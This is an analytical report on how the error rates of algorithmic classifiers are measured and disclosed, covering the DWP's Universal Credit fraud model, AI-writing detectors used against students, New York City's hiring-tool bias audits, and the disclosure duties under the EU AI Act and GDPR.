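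| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

A flag counts as correct if the employee declined the request. The figures for people over 65 come from a small, unusual group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data.

The DWP treats a result as good if both ratios move in the same direction. The result for couples was good by that test, even though flags on couples were correct only a quarter as often as flags on single people. The DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and for non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain it. It still judged that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running.

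The DWP's model looks much worse by Amsterdam's measure, the share of each group that a model wrongly flags. That share is the proportion of the group flagged multiplied by the proportion of those flags that are wrong. Both proportions were higher for people aged 55 to 65 than for those aged 35 to 44, so the older group was at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals. Amsterdam's data scientists had gone back to their training data because of a smaller gap than that. A wrong flag usually does less harm in Britain, though. Legitimate claimants whom the model flagged waited a median of one extra day, and nobody visited their homes. But up to half of them may have waited longer, and they had asked for the money because they could not manage until their first payment.

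Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered the DWP's optional equality questions for it to examine race, sex or disability.

### How often is a flag right?

The DWP has published no error rate. Its main performance figure is that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. A model with that figure could be right 3 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time, depending on how common fraud is.

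The DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between zero and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced in 2024–25, or at most 7.5 percent. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent, the model's flags would be right at most about 22 percent of the time, and at least 78 of every 100 people it flagged would be legitimate. This limit is rough, because the share of money lost may differ from the share of requests that were fraudulent. The DWP must know the true figure, since it needed it to calculate the 2.9.

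The random sample is still a strength. The DWP sends employees some requests that the model scored as low risk, so it can check for missed fraud as well as false alarms. It can keep doing this for as long as the model is in use, whereas Amsterdam had only a few months of results.

The model's direct benefits have been small. Schofield (2025), the DWP's top civil servant, told MPs in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that it had saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 declined requests. He credited the DWP's other controls with preventing far more fraud. In July 2026 the DWP wrote to the committee again, in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

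### Would disclosure help people cheat?

In December 2025 the DWP published a record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under the government's transparency standard. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields that the DWP had withheld under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. The withheld fields include the scale of use, the model's architecture, the quantity of training data and how the DWP cleaned those data.

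The argument has some force here, because people who invent a claim can also invent the claimant's details. A fraudster who learned that the model rarely flags people reporting an illness might report one, so even the subgroup figures could help criminals. But the DWP published those figures in 2025, after redacting them in the earlier analysis, so it evidently decided that releasing them was safe.

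The risk of disclosing other details depends on whether applicants can easily change the data the model uses. Amsterdam published the types of data that Smart Check used, some of which came from the city's own population register and would be hard to fake. The pilot was too short to show whether anyone exploited this information. A fraudster would gain more from knowing an exact threshold or the weight given to an answer that nobody verifies. Knowing the number of training records or the share of flags that turn out to be wrong seems unlikely to help.

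Readers can sometimes work out limits on a withheld figure from other figures. The model flagged claimants over 65 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. Since it cannot have flagged more than 100 percent of the older group, it flagged at most about 2 percent of the younger group.

Secrecy also makes official reassurances hard to assess. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model in August 2026. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified information had satisfied it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, and that the citizens it protects were at no greater risk of disadvantage. A model can avoid using nationality and still flag non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, as the DWP's own figures show. European citizens may have fared better than other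 foreign nationals, but the DWP has not published separate figures for them.

### What claimants were told

Amsterdam described Smart Check in a public register of algorithms. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in English translation, lists the kinds of data the model used and explains that employees would check each flag before anyone made a decision, but it gives no error rates. It was last updated in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot, and marks the model as out of use. It still states that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, but it omits the pilot's results.

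The DWP states in its general privacy policy that it may use artificial intelligence to process British claimants' data. It does not tell the employees who handle requests whether the model flagged them. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, since employees cannot defer to a score they have not seen, but it also means that a claimant whose advance is late has nobody to ask whether her request was flagged. If she is refused, she can appeal in the usual way, without knowing that a classifier was involved.

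In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the results were for each protected group. In its answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP said that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures for any group. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

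## AI-writing detectors and the students they accuse

Students accused of using AI often know that a classifier flagged them, because its score started the case, whereas British benefit claimants have no easy way to find out. An AI-writing detector estimates whether a person or a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. If it wrongly attributes an essay to a model, an honest student can get a mark of zero and spend months under investigation.

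### How a detector scores an essay

The simplest detectors run the essay through a language model and calculate the probability the model gives each word, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains. Researchers often express the result as perplexity. If the model typically gives each word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, which the detector treats as a sign of machine writing. But people who write in plain, common words also produce predictable text.

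Other detectors learn from examples. Pangram's developers trained a neural network on human texts and on AI-written texts that closely match them. The same paper describes GPTZero as a neural network trained on examples, but Epoch AI, a research group, says it relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within the text.

Turnitin sells a detector that many universities use. According to Dimashki's article *AI writing detection*, on the company's website, the software cuts an essay into overlapping segments, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores into a percentage, the share of the essay that AI may have written. A score of 100 percent therefore means that the detector attributed all the assessed text to AI, not that it is certain AI wrote it.

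Lecturers and administrators can see the score, but students can't. A lecturer who finds the score suspicious may talk to the student, call them to a viva (an oral examination) on the essay, or report them to an integrity officer or a misconduct panel. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* (2026), a guide for staff, warns that the score does not indicate whether a student has committed misconduct. The company Turnitin also says that nobody should penalise a student based on the score alone.

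### What Turnitin's error rates mean

Seven weeks after launching its detector in 2023, Turnitin reported that the detector performed differently in real use than in the laboratory. The company then ran it on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were more common when the detector attributed less than 20 percent of a paper to AI, so Turnitin marked those scores as unreliable and later stopped showing them. Turnitin put the false positive rate for higher scores at less than 1 percent of human-written papers. It gave no breakdown by the writers' first language.

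Dimashki's article words this differently, putting the risk of a false positive below 1 percent when a document scores above 20 percent. A lecturer could easily conclude that a student with a high score has less than a 1 percent chance of being innocent, a mistake known as the confusion of the inverse.

Turnitin also publishes a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4 percent. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* defines this as the chance that a person wrote a highlighted sentence. That is a false discovery rate, so it depends on the mix of papers tested. In an essay a student wrote entirely alone, every highlighted sentence is a mistake.

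### The 2023 test on non-native writers

The best-known independent test, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), found far higher error rates. It ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5 percent of the American ones as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

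Perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a language model to predict, probably explains much of this gap. The 18 essays that every detector flagged were significantly more predictable than the rest. In a comparison of 1,574 computer-science papers, abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries were also more predictable. But the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the comparison essays from American schoolchildren, so age and subject may also have contributed to the gap.

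People still cite this result. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), for example, begins with it. The result is good evidence about the detectors of early 2023, most of which used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but it does not establish how often today's products are wrong.

### Tests of newer detectors

Researchers have since tested commercial detectors on texts that people wrote before ChatGPT or, in one case, took from a collection of human writing:

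- Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 passages from news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. The University of Chicago and a Google Cloud research programme funded them.
- Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used real essays from applicants to an American master's programme. GPTZero gave them free access.
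- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They thank Pangram for access to its software.
- Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used 5,000 abstracts from a scientific journal.
- Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established writers, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 assorted texts.

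| Share of human texts wrongly flagged | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, by type of text | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Isley and colleagues, per essay | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues, per applicant | 0.3% | 0.8% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
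| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The admissions essays are the most relevant to students. They were private, so the detectors' developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The published novels and abstracts, however, could have been in the training data. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. This is encouraging, but there were so few false flags that a modest gap would have been hard to detect.

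Some of the low rates depend on how the researchers set up the detectors and counted the results. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each type of text, using the same texts they reported results on. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, while a university would probably use one threshold for everything. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only if the detector labelled it AI-written, and for GPTZero only if it did so with high confidence. When they also counted essays that Pangram labelled "mixed", it wrongly flagged 6 to 12 percent of applicants, depending on the year.

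A detector that makes no errors on 495 independent passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6 percent. But Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 writers. If a detector's errors depend on a writer's style, 99 writers are too few to rule out that it would repeatedly flag up to 3 percent of people by mistake.

None of these newer tests included Turnitin, so neither a student accused because of a Turnitin score nor the university can rely on Pangram's good results.

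### How likely is a flagged student to be innocent?

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 80 percent, and a university runs it on 1,000 essays. The chance that a flagged essay is human-written depends on how many of the 1,000 are AI-written.

| AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged essays that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 16 | 10 | 38% |
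| 1 in 10 | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 5 | 1% |

Many disciplinary codes require only that misconduct be more likely than not. A flag alone would meet that standard in the first row, where 62 percent of flagged students are guilty. A panel that relied on the flag alone would still punish almost four innocent students for every six guilty ones.

Other evidence can change the answer a great deal. Suppose all nine innocent students in the second row can show a convincing history of drafts, but only one in ten of the guilty can. Then 17 flagged students have such a history, and nine of them are innocent. If a panel ignored the drafts because the detector is "99 percent accurate", it would deprive those nine of their most important evidence.

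A flag is much stronger evidence when AI use is common. GPTZero labelled 29 percent of the admissions essays from 2025 as AI-written. If it still wrongly flagged no more than 0.3 percent of human-written essays, as in the years before ChatGPT, at most about one in 100 of those flags was false. That programme banned AI altogether, but in a course that allows some uses, a flag can be correct about the text without showing that the student broke a rule.

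A student also submits many essays. If a detector has a 1 percent false positive rate and its errors are independent, about one honest student in ten will be flagged at least once over ten essays (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent), and about one in three over 40 essays.

Errors might not be independent, because the same student's style could set off the detector repeatedly. In that case fewer students would get false flags, but some would get several. This clustering seems to have been mild in the admissions data. In 2022, Pangram labeled 2.8 percent of essays "AI" or "mixed". If its errors had been independent, about 13 percent of applicants with five essays would have had at least one such label. The actual share was 12 percent.

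A lecturer who keeps trying detectors until one gives a high score will accuse many more honest students than any single detector's error rate implies. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors of their own, each set to flag 1 percent of human abstracts, and together they flagged 12 percent. Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 selected articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. The two detectors gave different answers on 118 of the 1,000.

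### Edited text and new language models

Most of these tests treat a text as either human or AI-written, but many students write an essay themselves and have AI improve the wording. Karr and colleagues had a language model revise the 306 older abstracts. Neither detector had flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64 percent of the revised versions and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. The instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so the detectors were arguably correct in flagging text that AI had altered. But the score does not measure whether the ideas were the author's own, which may be what the university's rules are about.

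New language models can also make an old test result misleading. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts. The detector Pangram missed 6.5 percent of the texts from one model and 79.8 percent from another. Some recent models were among the easiest to detect, so a model's age was not a good guide. The researchers call a detector's accuracy provisional and recommend checking it again whenever a new model comes out. On 30 September 2026, before they published the results, Pangram retired the version they had tested.

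When a detector misses more AI essays, it also harms honest students, because a flag becomes weaker evidence that an essay is AI-written. If one essay in ten is AI-written and the sensitivity of the detector in the table above fell from 80 to 20 percent, it would catch only 20 of the 100 AI essays but still flag nine honest ones. The share of flagged essays that are innocent would rise from 10 to 31 percent, even though the false positive rate stayed the same.

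Turnitin's list of updates, *AI writing detection model*, shows that the company changed its English detector in August 2025, October 2025 and February 2026. Turnitin says the last two changes improved recall (also called sensitivity) while keeping the false positive rate low, but gives no figures. Existing reports keep their old scores unless someone resubmits the essay. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft and a final version of the same essay might therefore get different scores.

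Turnitin's figure of less than 1 percent has stayed the same through all these updates. A student can't tell whether it applies to the version that assessed her essay unless the university tells her the version, the test date and the language models the test covered. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks.

### Scores as evidence

In January 2026 a New York trial court annulled a misconduct finding that had begun with a detector. Turnitin had given a score of 100 percent to a history essay by Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, and his professor reported him. Newby denied using AI to write it and sent the integrity officer results from two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0 percent. The officer found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and rejected his appeal.

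Marber (2026), the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, held that the professor's email to Newby undermined the accusation. The professor had written, after the finding, that he expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but the office wrote in its letter that the professor had found Newby responsible. Each had apparently left the decision to the other. Marber also found that Adelphi had denied Newby the adviser its rules promised, failed to consider his detector results, and let the same officer decide the appeal.

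Marber did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or require Adelphi to tell students the detector's error rate. Adelphi maintained that the detector was reliable and that the professor had also considered the essay's content, according to Newsday. Newby's own detector results were not strong evidence either, since a detector that misses many AI-written essays will often give a guilty student a score of zero. The university still had to consider them, because its rules entitled him to a meaningful chance to be heard.

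Students in England and Wales can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In July 2025 the OIA told universities to bear in mind the limitations of detectors and consider whether the tools might be biased against disabled students or students whose first language is not English, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025).

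In one of several cases the OIA published at the same time, a student whose first language was not English had told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google, and the panel took this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. Aformeziem reports in *Catching the wrong students* that the OIA partly upheld the complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin was less reliable for such students.

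The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes another international student, whose university called them to a viva because of a Turnitin score. The student said the long delay since submission had affected their memory of the work, and the OIA found the complaint justified. A viva can correct a detector's mistake only if it is held soon enough that an honest student can be expected to remember the work.

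The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted during a viva to using AI without declaring it, so the university did not need a detector to prove it. The OIA's *Casework note* says that complaints about AI remain few, but the low number does not show how many students accept a penalty without complaining.

### Whether to keep the detectors

Washington State University cancelled its contract for AI-detection software in February 2026, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The university estimated that, with a 1 percent false positive rate, the software had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. The real number could be lower, because the estimate assumes that people wrote every assignment and that Turnitin-style claims of "less than 1 percent" mean exactly 1 percent. A stronger reason for cancelling was that the university's hearing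 boards cleared the student in a third of the AI cases they decided from 2023 to 2025, because there was no evidence apart from the detector's score. Vanderbilt had turned off Turnitin's detector in 2023, and Yale does not use such software either.

Investigations can harm even students who are cleared. Y94 (2025), a radio station, reported that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. The university called the figures "substantially overstated", but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating them. One nursing student waited six months with "results withheld" on her transcript, which could have kept her from getting a graduate job. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

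The best argument for keeping detectors is that lecturers will suspect students with or without them. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. The officers' AUC was 0.70, and about a third of the essays they suspected had been labelled human by GPTZero. They also gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written. A lecturer who knows a student's earlier work might do better, but a university that relies on lecturers' suspicions has no false positive rate to publish.

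Detectors also protect students who follow the rules from having to compete for marks with students who don't. The low error rates for Pangram and GPTZero make this argument stronger than it was in 2023, at least where a university bans AI altogether and uses a version that has been independently tested on student essays. The argument is weaker where students are allowed to edit their work with AI, or where busy staff treat the score as conclusive. Dimashki advises talking to the student before making any accusation, and imposing no penalty if doubt remains after an investigation.

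## What New York City and the European Union require to be disclosed

A university that accuses a student because of a detector's score can usually decide whether to tell her how often the detector is wrong. But employers in New York City that use certain automated hiring tools must publish figures comparing how often the tools select people of different sexes and races, though these figures are not error rates. The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk classifiers to tell deployers how accurate the classifiers are. Developers will not have to tell the people affected, and the duty will start in December 2027 at the earliest.

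### New York's bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI systems, the employer must give this notice ten business days in advance. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, although the employer does not have to provide one.

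The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 300 men and 180 women to an interviewer. The selection rates are 30 percent and 22.5 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases is that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity.

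The auditor must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Averages by sex or race alone could conceal a low ratio for one combination, as they could have concealed IBM's errors on darker-skinned women. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

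### Why the impact ratio is not an error rate

Suppose the developer adjusts the tool so that it advances 240 of the 800 women, and that somebody knows which applicants could do the job, though employers normally don't.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Passed to an interviewer | 300 | 240 |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Able to do the job | 400 | 320 |
| Able to do the job and passed on | 270 | 96 |
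| Share of able applicants rejected | 32.5% | 70% |

The impact ratio is now perfect, but the tool rejects able women more than twice as often as able men. It could have produced these results by assessing the men carefully and choosing the women at random. An accurate tool can also have a low impact ratio. If a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, which 40 percent of the male applicants and 20 percent of the female applicants hold, a tool that selected exactly the licence-holders would make no mistakes but have an impact ratio of 0.5.

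Selection rates are practical to use because an employer can always count whom the tool selected. It never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done, just as a court cannot observe whether a detained defendant would have been arrested again. A low ratio can also reveal a serious problem, such as a tool that penalises gaps in employment and so rejects many mothers. It gives the employer a reason to investigate, but a rejected candidate cannot learn from it how likely the tool was to be wrong about her.

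Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone assessed, regardless of the employer's own cutoff. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women scored above the median, the published ratio would be 1.0. But if the employer interviewed only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them were men, women would be interviewed at a quarter of the rate of men.

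The audit may not describe the employer's own applicants, because an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on data from other employers, and an auditor can use test data if there are too few real cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems with the reliability of the data and with the impact ratio itself, among other difficulties. They work for a company that developed software for these audits, so they have an interest in better audits but also detailed experience of the existing ones.

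### Who complies, and who checks

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

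Employers also take a legal risk when they publish an unfavourable audit. *Pramana* notes that older federal discrimination laws already apply to AI hiring tools, so a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a lawsuit. That could happen even to the warehouse whose tool made no mistakes. A competitor can avoid that risk by deciding that the city's disclosure law does not cover it. This may be why the published ratios look so good, and it means they should not be taken as typical of hiring tools in the city.

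The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number of companies and found 17 such cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They also found problems with how the department handled complaints.

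The department has a difficult job, since candidates who don't know that a tool rejected them won't complain about it. The 17 cases were also only *potential* breaches, because of the same uncertainty about who is covered. But they involved more than half of the companies, which is a large share, and the department missed all but one of them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would let candidates see more impact ratios, but it would not add error rates to them.

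### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to the performance explanation that the UK guidance recommends. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, education and policing, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

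Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without setting a minimum. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy. A developer that knew its eye-screening system was less accurate on photographs taken in bright rooms would have to warn clinics.

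Neither article specifies which metrics are relevant. The supplier of the hypothetical welfare office's fraud classifier might declare an accuracy of 94.85 percent and argue that it had complied, although 86 percent of the people its system flags are honest. An office that understood how these two figures differ could ask for the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, but the Act names neither.

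The instructions must cover the system's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". This leaves room for judgement, as does the UK guide's suggestion to document group error rates "if relevant". A new Article 4a in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets developers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Deployers are allowed but not required to do this, so a welfare office can choose not to measure its error rate for an ethnic minority.

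Article 15 treats robustness as resilience to faults, errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with the classifier. A developer might achieve it with backup systems. If a system continues to learn after release, the developer must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data for later training. A fraud classifier retrained only on the people it had flagged could create such a loop. Cybersecurity includes protection against people who corrupt the training data or design inputs to fool the model. The developer must state in the instructions the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that it tested and that the deployer can expect.

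### What the affected person is owed

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system and to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Such a notice would have told many British benefit claimants and American patients something they did not know, but it does not have to include any of the performance figures that the deployer received from the developer.

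Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer after a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), which reproduces the article.

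The welfare office could probably comply by writing: "A computer system gave your application a high risk score. Because of that score, and because the rent you declared did not match our records, a caseworker opened an investigation." The applicant would learn what the system did and which facts mattered, and she could correct the rent figure, but she would not learn how often a high score is wrong.

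Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, call the Article 86 right to an explanation the only individual right in the strict sense that the Act gives affected people. They interpret it fairly broadly, applying it whenever a deployer uses a system in a way that could substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. A deployer could not avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it had used a high-risk system only for minor tasks. But the right is limited to systems listed in Annex III, so a patient whose doctor relied on a sepsis alert regulated only as a medical device would not have it.

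Affected people may be able to find the accuracy figures indirectly. Developers must register Annex III systems in an EU database, and for most kinds of system, the public entry must include the instructions for use. The instructions for police and border-control systems are not public. A job applicant who knew the name of the system that rejected her could look up its declared accuracy there, but that figure, like those in a model card, would come from the developer's own tests.

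### Could the right to an explanation include accuracy?

One argument for including accuracy is based on the purpose of Article 86. According to recital 171, in the Act's introductory text, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner think people mainly want to know the system's role to judge their chances of a successful challenge. Those chances depend partly on how reliable the system is. Someone flagged by a classifier that is right 14 percent of the time has a much stronger case than someone flagged by one that is right 95 percent of the time, even if both classifiers played the same role. Passing on the figure would also take little effort, since the deployer would already have it in the developer's instructions.

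The wording of the Act supports the opposite reading. Articles 13 and 15 refer to accuracy, metrics and performance for particular groups, but Article 86 uses none of those terms. Its title refers to *individual* decision-making, whereas an error rate describes many decisions. A deployer could also object that a figure from the developer's tests might mislead people about how well the system performs in the deployer's own use, as Epic's published AUC would have misled patients in Michigan.

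That objection is a better reason for deployers to measure their own errors than to stay silent. Still, the difference in wording makes a general right to error rates unlikely. An affected person would have a better argument if the deployer had treated the score as strong evidence. If a university expelled a student mainly because of a classifier's output, it could hardly give a meaningful explanation of the output's role without explaining why it trusted the classifier.

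### Dun & Bradstreet and trade secrets

People in the EU already have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's highest court interpreted this phrase in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer, known as CK, whom a phone company turned down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Austria's data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, but the agency cited trade secrets and refused to add to what it had already told her. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data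 "equal weighting", and the information it sent her included a score that indicated very good credit, contrary to the assessment behind the refusal.

An Austrian court then asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

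The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. For instance, the agency could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The agency also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the score it had sent to CK.

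The judges discussed accuracy in two senses, whether CK's personal data were correct, which she could check under another part of Article 15, and whether the agency's account matched what it had really done. Neither sense covers the score's error rate. Even the expert's full list would not have shown how many people with CK's score fail to pay their phone bills. The agency could explain clearly and truthfully what would have changed a score even if that score could not predict unpaid bills.

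The court's decision on trade secrets could help people who want more than that. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Under the same decision, EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Eric Loomis had no such review in Wisconsin, where even the judges never saw how COMPAS weighted its inputs.

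An error rate would be easier to disclose than a formula. A competitor could not copy a credit score just by knowing that 30 percent of the people it rejects would have repaid. The figure might still be commercially sensitive, especially if it was bad, but that is a weak reason to keep it from the people harmed by the errors. But the court ordered a balance between secrecy and the information a person is entitled to, and it did not say that this information includes error rates.

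As in the UK, the right applies mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender or other company relies heavily on the score. The right therefore covers many credit scores.

### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed many of them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

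| Duty or right | Who receives the information | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful information about automated decisions (GDPR, Article 15) | Affected person | Already applies |
| Permission to use sensitive data in bias tests (AI Act, Article 4a) | Nobody | Already applies |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the instructions (Articles 13 and 15) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
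| Notice that an Annex III system is in use (Article 26) | Affected person | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Affected person | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably little use yet |

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also says the delay is limited to Chapter III. On this reading, a job applicant rejected today could already demand an explanation.

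But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new start date, the Act applies to its developer and deployer only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The only rules stated to apply to all such systems regardless are those on prohibited practices. Every recruitment classifier in use today was on the market before December 2027, so the applicant's claim would probably fail. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

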